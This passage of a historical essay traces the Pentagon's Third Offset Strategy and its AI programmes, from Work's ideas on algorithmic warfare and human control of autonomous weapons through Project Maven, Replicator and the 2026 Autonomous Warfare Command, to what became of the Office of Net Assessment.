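Work admitted that many people in the Pentagon doubted that anyone could perfect and protect such a network, and he had some doubts himself about keeping it connected. After about a decade of wargames, he had concluded that networks under attack break up into smaller ones, and he told Brookings that he did not expect to have the full network in the first hour of a war. The missile's report might then never reach headquarters. Giving the missile more autonomy would solve that problem, but it would also leave more of the decision to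 the missile.

### The 2017 budget request

The Pentagon asked for fairly little money to try these ideas out. Defense News (2016) quoted a senior official, whom it did not name, as putting Third Offset spending at $3.6 billion in the fiscal 2017 request and $18 billion over five years. Carter's testimony to Congress, in the Department of Defense's *Submitted Statement*, gives the total request as $582.7 billion, so the strategy's share was about 0.6 per cent. The official's five-year breakdown was:

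| Purpose | Five-year sum |
|---|---|
| Countering A2/AD | $3 billion |
| Submarines and undersea warfare | $3 billion |
| Human-machine collaboration and teaming | $3 billion |
| Cyber and electronic warfare | $1.7 billion |
| Guided munitions | $500 million |
| Wargames and tests of new concepts | $500 million |

These items come to only $11.7 billion. Inside Defense reported that more than $6 billion of the programme was classified, which accounts for the rest. The figures also depend on what officials chose to count. Mike McCord, the Pentagon's comptroller, said the budget system had no tag for Third Offset programmes. AI was more prominent in Work's speeches than in this breakdown, although some of the undersea, cyber and classified money may also have paid for autonomy.

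### Algorithmic warfare

Work called fighting with such a network "algorithmic warfare", a phrase that also appeared in the formal title of Project Maven, the AI project he established in April 2017. He explained the idea most fully after leaving office, in the book chapter *AI, Autonomy, and the Third Offset Strategy*. He meant putting many autonomous systems, each with a narrow task and under human supervision, into all four grids of the battle network. A sensor could identify objects itself instead of sending raw data to a processing centre. Other programs would look for patterns, suggest plans or manage the contest over radio frequencies. Each would save some time, and together they might let American forces act faster than any enemy could.

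Work considered each of these changes evolutionary but thought that together they might be revolutionary. Krepinevich had reasoned similarly in 1992, when he expected the breakthrough to come from joining existing systems. Work reserved the term "military-technical revolution" for a later stage he called robotic warfare. For much the same reasons as in *20YY*, he expected militaries to use more machines and fewer people, until fighting took a new form.

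He did not expect the machines to be error-free. The strategy's working definition of machine intelligence required only that a machine decide faster than people and at least as well. That standard is sensible if machines and people make similar mistakes, but a person's error usually affects one ship or one battery, while a fault in a shared program can appear everywhere the program runs. An enemy may also cause the fault deliberately. Work told Brookings that someone who got into a learning machine could make it learn the wrong things, and that he had asked the Board for a second study, on countering AI and autonomy.

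### Human control

Work argued that only humans should decide to use lethal force, and that machines should act alone only where people were too slow. He gave three cases:

- In cyber defence, a learning machine has to respond at the moment an attack begins.
- In electronic warfare, it has to answer new signals as they appear.
- In missile defence, there may be no time to consult anyone. The US Navy's Aegis system has had an automatic mode since 1986 for attacks by, say, 60 missiles at two or three times the speed of sound. Israel's Iron Dome works out which incoming rockets will land on empty ground and does not fire at them.

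All three are defensive. Work told Brookings that for offensive attacks, a human would always decide and the machine would carry out the order. In October 2016, Carter also promised that a human being would always be in charge of decisions about the use of force, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Autonomy Should Be Fully Integrated, Carefully Limited*.

The Pentagon's written policy was less absolute. Directive 3000.09, issued in November 2012, required designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It defined an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human intervention. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only the targets, or specific groups of targets, that a person has selected. The directive allowed semi-autonomous weapons. It also allowed supervised autonomous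 weapons to defend crewed ships and bases against sudden or massed attacks, provided that the weapons did not select people as targets. Most other autonomous weapons that used lethal force needed approval from senior officials before development and again before fielding.

One of Work's examples shows how much discretion this left to weapons. Before an attack on the Japanese fleet in 1944, the air group commander of the carrier *Lexington* told the pilots to attack a carrier if they found one, otherwise a battleship, then a heavy cruiser, and so on down the list. Work said that the Pentagon would give autonomous weapons the same kind of order. A human would designate the types of target and their priority, and the weapon would find one and hit it. He regarded this as human control, but the human decides before launch only which types of ship to attack, and the weapon picks the actual ship.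 A pilot might notice that a supposed cruiser was a hospital ship or was surrendering. The Board had listed judgement and the understanding of whole scenes among the abilities that machines might acquire only in the long term.

Work was also inconsistent about the fifth component, which he called both "semi-autonomous" and "autonomous" in the same speech. In the interview with Eliason, he accepted that the Pentagon still had to debate how to keep humans involved in decisions about lethal force.

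That debate mattered because human control and speed can conflict. If a commander has to approve every strike, the network can act only as fast as the commander decides. Work predicted that authoritarian governments, which distrust their own people, would prefer full automation. He cited the Soviet design for the reconnaissance-strike complex and a remark by Valery Gerasimov, Russia's chief of the General Staff, that fully robotic units might soon fight independently. If he was right, the rival would have the faster network. Work bet that people using machines would make decisions good enough to outweigh the delay, citing the chess tournament and his confidence in American troops. Krepinevich's warning about forces on a "hair-trigger" also applied, because each side would have reason to remove human checks if it feared the other already had.

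### Fast followers

The simplest objection to an AI offset is that rivals can buy AI too. *20YY* had acknowledged that it came mostly from commercial firms. Alan Easterling of Northrop Grumman, a large defence contractor, told the Brookings audience that Google had 1,200 researchers working on AI, far more than his company could assign. He said the technology was spreading so fast that it almost seemed to cancel out an offset while the Pentagon was still developing it.

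Work conceded most of this. He told CNAS that American officials in the 1970s had known the Soviets could not follow them into advanced information technology, but that nobody could assume the same about China. He expected many "fast followers", and USNI News quoted him in October 2016 as saying that "we may only have an advantage of five years". He was content for others to follow as long as the United States kept innovating and stayed ahead.

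Work's main reply was that the technology itself would not decide the competition. Like Krepinevich, he pointed to Germany, which between the world wars had best combined technology available to every major power. He thought the United States had a head start in the skills needed to do this. Its services were used to fighting together, it had run theatre-wide battle networks since 1990, and it had allies who could contribute. He told Eliason that even a small country could write an algorithm that improved the whole coalition's network.

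He also counted on people, because he expected young Americans who had grown up with computers in a democracy to show more initiative than their counterparts in an authoritarian army. When a journalist at CNAS asked him whether any of this was permanent, he promised only a marked advantage in people at the start, not an enduring one. If rivals learned to trust their junior officers and let them fail, he said, "that's going to be a problem". He speculated optimistically, without giving an example, that such a change might make their armed forces more democratic, which would be good for the United States in the long run.

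Work's reply explains why a rival could buy the same AI and still lose. It does not show that the United States would reorganize fastest, and the comparison with the 1930s raises doubt about that, because Britain had lost its early lead. Rivals can also copy concepts and organization, though more slowly than software, and Work himself said that Chinese and Russian planners wanted their services to fight together as the American services did. The Board had found that the Pentagon's own progress from remote control to autonomy was slow. Staying ahead also meant always preparing the "offset after next", and Work acknowledged in his chapter that thinking about it had never gone much beyond brainstorming and assigning different time horizons to different offices.

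## What the strategy produced and what became of ONA, to December 2026

Project Maven came closer than anything else in the Third Offset Strategy to the learning network Work had described, though it began with only a small part of it. American drones over Iraq and Syria were recording far more video than analysts could watch, so in April 2017 Work ordered a small team to automate part of the analysts' job.

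People first labelled vehicles, buildings and other objects in thousands of video frames. Engineers used these frames to train image-recognition software, which marked similar objects in new video for an analyst to check. Units fighting Islamic State had the first versions by December 2017, which was very fast for the Pentagon.

Google supplied some of the software. In April 2018 more than 3,000 of its employees signed a letter arguing that the company should not be in the business of war, and about a dozen resigned. In June Google decided to let the contract lapse the following year and published principles that ruled out AI for weapons. The project continued with other companies, mainly the data-analysis firm Palantir. Google dropped its pledge on weapons in February 2025.

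Maven has since grown well beyond drone video. Palantir's Maven Smart System puts satellite images, radar tracks and intelligence reports on one map, where staff can choose a target and pass it to a unit able to strike. In 2024 an official at US Central Command told Bloomberg that Maven had helped find targets for air strikes in Iraq and Syria. In 2025 the Pentagon raised the ceiling on Palantir's contract to about $1.3 billion.

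Emelia Probasco, a researcher at Georgetown University, reported in 2024 that an Army corps using the system in exercises had needed about 20 people to match the targeting output of a headquarters that had needed more than 2,000 in the 2003 Iraq war. This is good evidence for Work's claim that software could save time and staff, but it comes from exercises, and a capable enemy would try to jam or deceive the system.

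### Two offices for faster innovation

Ashton Carter opened the Defense Innovation Unit in Silicon Valley in 2015 to buy from companies that did not normally sell to the military. It started slowly, and in 2016 he replaced its leaders and had it report directly to him. The unit used a type of contract that let it pay for a prototype within months and then move to production without a second competition. In one early project, programmers wrote useful software to replace the whiteboard on which staff in Qatar had planned aerial refuelling by hand, but this was far from a network that could outpace China's.

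The Strategic Capabilities Office looked for new uses for weapons the Pentagon already had. It helped turn the Navy's SM-6 air-defence missile into one that could also hit ships, and in October 2016 it released 103 tiny drones from three fighter jets to fly as a swarm. Its budget grew from $125 million in 2014 to $530 million in 2016. The strategy can be credited with some of that growth but not with creating the office, which Carter founded in August 2012 as Deputy Secretary, according to the Department of Defense's official list of senior posts (2026).

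Both offices outlasted the strategy, but their place in the Pentagon kept changing. The Strategic Capabilities Office moved under the research and engineering chief in 2018, returned to the Deputy Secretary's authority in 2019 and gained control of its own administration in January 2025. In January 2026 Hegseth, who had become Secretary of Defense a year earlier, regrouped the Pentagon's innovation offices under its chief technology officer. He also replaced three oversight bodies with one, Breaking Defense reported.

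### The services and their fleets

Neither office could buy a fleet, because the armed services controlled most of the money for ships, aircraft and troops. Greg Grant, Work's former aide, remembers the services as the main obstacle. In *Interview with Greg Grant* (Manea, 2025), he said that the Navy wanted more ships and the Air Force more fighters, and that both clung to a plan to fight through China's defences because it justified "the capability and capacity combinations they love". Work's team wanted instead to make those defences irrelevant.

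The services replied that they still had to pay for their existing fleets. Regional commanders asked for ships and squadrons every day, the wars in Afghanistan and Iraq had worn out equipment, and Congress had capped the budget. A service that gave up ships for technology that did not yet work might have neither when a crisis came.

The dispute became public in December 2015, when Carter told the Navy to buy 40 small coastal warships instead of 52 and spend the savings on missiles, aircraft and submarines. He complained that the Navy had put the number of ships ahead of their ability to win a war. Carter had the better argument about those ships, which had weak defences against modern missiles. The services' general point was harder to answer, because most of what Work wanted was still experimental.

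Work did get the services to discuss the problem together. Grant recalled that at a meeting in Norfolk, General H. R. McMaster, who was developing the Army's future concepts, said the people who did his job in all the services had never been in the same room before.

### After Work

Work left in July 2017, and his senior panel and its working group wound down that year. The new leadership dropped the name "Third Offset", but many of the ideas survived in the National Defense Strategy that Secretary of Defense Jim Mattis issued in January 2018. The strategy put competition with China and Russia ahead of terrorism and promised broad investment in autonomy and AI, including commercial technology. In June 2018 the Pentagon created the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center to spread AI through the services.

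Gentile and colleagues used three tests to judge the strategy in their 2021 history for RAND:

- On whether it had offset Chinese and Russian capabilities, they thought it was too early to tell.
- On whether the 2018 strategy had adopted its core principles, they judged it a success.
- On whether it had helped the Pentagon to cooperate with Silicon Valley, they also judged it a success.

They judged less favorably the popular version of the strategy, which held that a few technologies such as AI would restore American superiority. They wrote that it would be "difficult to argue" that this version had succeeded.

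The first test matters most because the strategy was meant to offset those capabilities. No war has tested the balance, but in November 2025 Grant said that China had the world's leading missile force and the sensors to aim it, and that American forces near Taiwan would be heavily outnumbered.

The second test is easier to pass, because a document can adopt an idea long before anyone funds it. Mattis's team also had its own reasons to worry about China. Gentile and colleagues accept that the Third Offset might not have directly caused the change in thinking, but they believe it "almost certainly made a significant contribution". That seems fair given how unwelcome the idea had been in 2014.

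Their verdict on Silicon Valley looked doubtful after the Google protest but has seemed more accurate since. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. By then the companies had their own commercial reasons to seek government work, so the strategy deserves only part of the credit.

### Martinage's proposals, twelve years on

In 2014, Martinage hoped to see a first working version of his global surveillance and strike network by the mid-2020s. Some of its parts now exist, but no one has built the network as he designed it.

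| Proposal | What happened |
|---|---|
| New long-range bomber | The B-21 first flew in November 2023. The Air Force plans to base the first operational aircraft in South Dakota in 2027. |
| Uncrewed strike aircraft for carriers | In 2016 the Navy turned its project into a refuelling drone, the MQ-25. |
| More missiles on submarines | New Virginia-class submarines will have room for 28 more cruise missiles each, but construction is running late. |
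| Large uncrewed undersea vehicles | Boeing delivered the first Orca, a test vehicle, in December 2023, after long delays and cost overruns. |
| Weapon pods on the seabed | DARPA researched the idea. The Pentagon has announced no deployed system. |
| Electromagnetic guns | The Navy stopped work in 2021. A battleship that President Trump announced in December 2025 would carry one. |
| Lasers for defence | The Navy has put lasers on a few ships, mainly to destroy or blind drones. |
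| Airborne layer for communications | The Pentagon put its main effort into large numbers of small satellites, and launched the first operational group in September 2025. |
| Ground-based missiles to block a rival | The Army took a launcher for long-range missiles to the Philippines in 2024, and the Marines have anti-ship missiles on uncrewed trucks. |

The ground-based missiles came closest to his plan. The Army could field its new launcher only because the United States left a treaty with Moscow in 2019 that had banned American land-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. The Marines went furthest in giving up older weapons to pay for new ones, and from 2020 they got rid of all their tanks. Grant calls the Third Offset the "intellectual foundation" for much of the later thinking about how the services should fight, and he recalls Work asking the Army and Marines for new concepts.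 Although Grant has a stake in this account, the sequence of events supports it.

The loss of the carrier strike drone did the most damage to Martinage's design, which depended on uncrewed aircraft that could fly far into defended airspace. A tanker extends the range of crewed fighters, so the Navy used the new technology to support the aircraft it already preferred. The Air Force is now testing uncrewed jets that fly alongside fighters, an approach close to Work's combat teaming. These jets are cheaper and have a shorter range than the aircraft Martinage wanted.

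The Pentagon had already begun the bomber and the submarine module when he wrote, and he was arguing for more of them, so the table doesn't measure his influence.

### From Replicator to a drone command

The later drone programmes look more like *20YY* than like Martinage's report. In August 2023 Deputy Secretary Kathleen Hicks announced Replicator, which was to field several thousand autonomous systems within two years to counter China's advantage in numbers. She wanted machines that were "small, smart, cheap, and many", much as Work and Brimley had in 2014. Hicks presented Replicator as a response to China's military build-up and did not trace it to the Third Offset, so the similarity does not prove a direct link. The Defense Innovation Unit, which Carter had set up while Work was deputy secretary, ran much of the programme.

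Press reports put deliveries in the hundreds by the August 2025 deadline. Some machines were expensive or unreliable, and coordinating different makers' drones through software proved difficult. The expense bears out the main doubt about *20YY*, that uncrewed systems might not stay cheap. The Pentagon passed the work to a new Defense Autonomous Warfare Group under US Special Operations Command.

Hegseth's AI strategy of January 2026 went further than anything Work had proposed. In it, Hegseth called for an "AI-first" force and set up seven leading projects. One was to develop tactics for swarms, and another was to build AI agents to help manage battles, from planning a campaign to striking a target. These two projects resemble Work's combat teaming and human-machine collaboration. But Work had expected people to stay ahead of machines wherever judgement mattered, while Hegseth treated slow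 adoption as a greater danger than imperfect systems.

It also told officials to write contracts that allowed any lawful use of a company's AI, which led to a second dispute with a supplier. According to Defense One's *Former head of ‘Pentagon’s think tank’ joins Anthropic* (2026), the White House designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk in March, after the company declined to let the government use its tools for mass surveillance of Americans or to guide fully autonomous weapons. Google's employees had objected in 2018 to any part in military targeting, whereas Anthropic already worked for the Pentagon and the dispute was over who would set the limits on how its AI was used.

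The Joint AI Center, the Pentagon's office in charge of AI, became part of a new Chief Digital and AI Office in 2022. The Pentagon put this new office under its research and engineering chief in August 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Realignment of DOD’s Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)* (2025). It is now called the Super Intelligence Office, a change Trump ordered. Vincent (2026), in *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*, reported that outside experts wanted the office to publish more about its work, as its predecessor had.

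Hegseth has also dealt with the services' resistance more directly than Work did. In July 2026 he created a single manager for uncrewed systems and for defences against them, a post that took authority from the services, according to Scanlon (2026), in *Hegseth creates powerful new drone office, pulling authority from the military services*. On 30 September he announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, which Peniston (2026), in *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’*, described as the military's twelfth combatant command. Myers and Tucker (2026), in *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command*, reported that each service will set up a component of the command.

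The command does not exist yet. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that a memorandum of 30 November set a deadline of 7 January for proposing a commander to Trump and a start date of 1 October 2027 for operations. A new combatant command needs legislation, but according to the memorandum, Hegseth could delegate existing powers if Congress did not act. Owen West took leave from running the Defense Innovation Unit to lead the project.

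The command's mission includes "winning the cost exchange", which means making an enemy spend more to destroy a drone than the drone cost. Marshall and Martinage had reasoned about costs in much the same way, but Hegseth chose an older precedent and named the project after Agincourt, where English archers beat a larger French army in 1415. Vincent notes that France went on to win the war. The comparison, like Work's story of the first two offsets, is more useful as inspiration than as evidence.

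### ONA after Marshall

Marshall retired in January 2015, and James Baker, a retired Air Force officer, directed ONA from May 2015 until March 2025. ONA continued to study the military balance with China and Russia. Its Overmatch Brief used maps and charts to show how far Chinese missiles could reach around Taiwan and how much farther Russian artillery could fire than American guns. Grant told Manea that the brief contained little new information and was separate from the Third Offset, but that it alarmed Senator John McCain and others in Congress. It gave legislators a reason to support the kind of changes Work wanted.

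ONA also took up AI directly. In 2016 Defense One summarised an ONA study that described a "Cambrian explosion" in robotics and AI, which would make war cheaper and faster and reduce the value of very expensive platforms such as $90 million jets. The study came after the Defense Science Board had advised Work on autonomy, so it can't have started his turn to AI. Ukraine's use of cheap drones against Russian ships and air defences has since borne out the point about cost.

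On 13 March 2025 Hegseth ordered ONA's "disestablishment", though he intended to rebuild the office. His memorandum reassigned its staff and cancelled its contracts, according to Breaking Defense's *Hegseth ‘disestablishing’ Office of Net Assessment, Pentagon’s strategic analysis specialists* (2025). *Hegseth to restructure Office of Net Assessment* (Bertuca, 2025) quoted the Pentagon's spokesman as saying that the decision would focus resources on "the most pressing national security challenges". Defense One reported that a spokesperson also described the decision as one of several cuts to research with no immediate application to weapons.

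Senator Chuck Grassley had wanted ONA closed for years. The Independent quoted him as calling it "wasteful and ineffective" and reported his estimate that closing it would save more than $20 million a year. He objected in part to ONA's contracts, worth about $1 million, with Stefan Halper, an academic who had also been an informant in the FBI's investigation of Trump's 2016 campaign. The Pentagon's inspector general found in 2019 that ONA had not kept full records of Halper's work. That was a real failing, but better supervision of contracts would have fixed it, and $20 million was about 0.002 per cent of the defence budget.

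Critics of the closure thought the Pentagon could not easily replace ONA. Krepinevich, who had written the office's 1992 assessment, argued in CNAS's *The Pentagon’s Endangered Brain Trust* (2025) that its staff of only about a dozen had recognised China's military ambitions decades before most of Washington. In *Lights Out at the Office of Net Assessment* (2025), Yang warned that a turn to short-term priorities would weaken American analysis of Chinese strategy and make miscalculation more likely. The plan to rebuild ONA around the Secretary's priorities was also risky, because analysts whose task is to support a programme find it harder to challenge a Secretary's thinking, as Carter had asked the office to do in 2015.

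The Pentagon restored ONA in October 2025 with a smaller budget and a lower rank. In June 2026, the Department of Defense listed ONA's directorship among posts it had abolished or downgraded. Defense One described the new ONA only as smaller, and named neither a director nor any current work on AI. Baker joined Anthropic in May 2026 to study how AI affects American institutions and competition with China. He told Defense One that too few people were thinking about AI systems that improve themselves.
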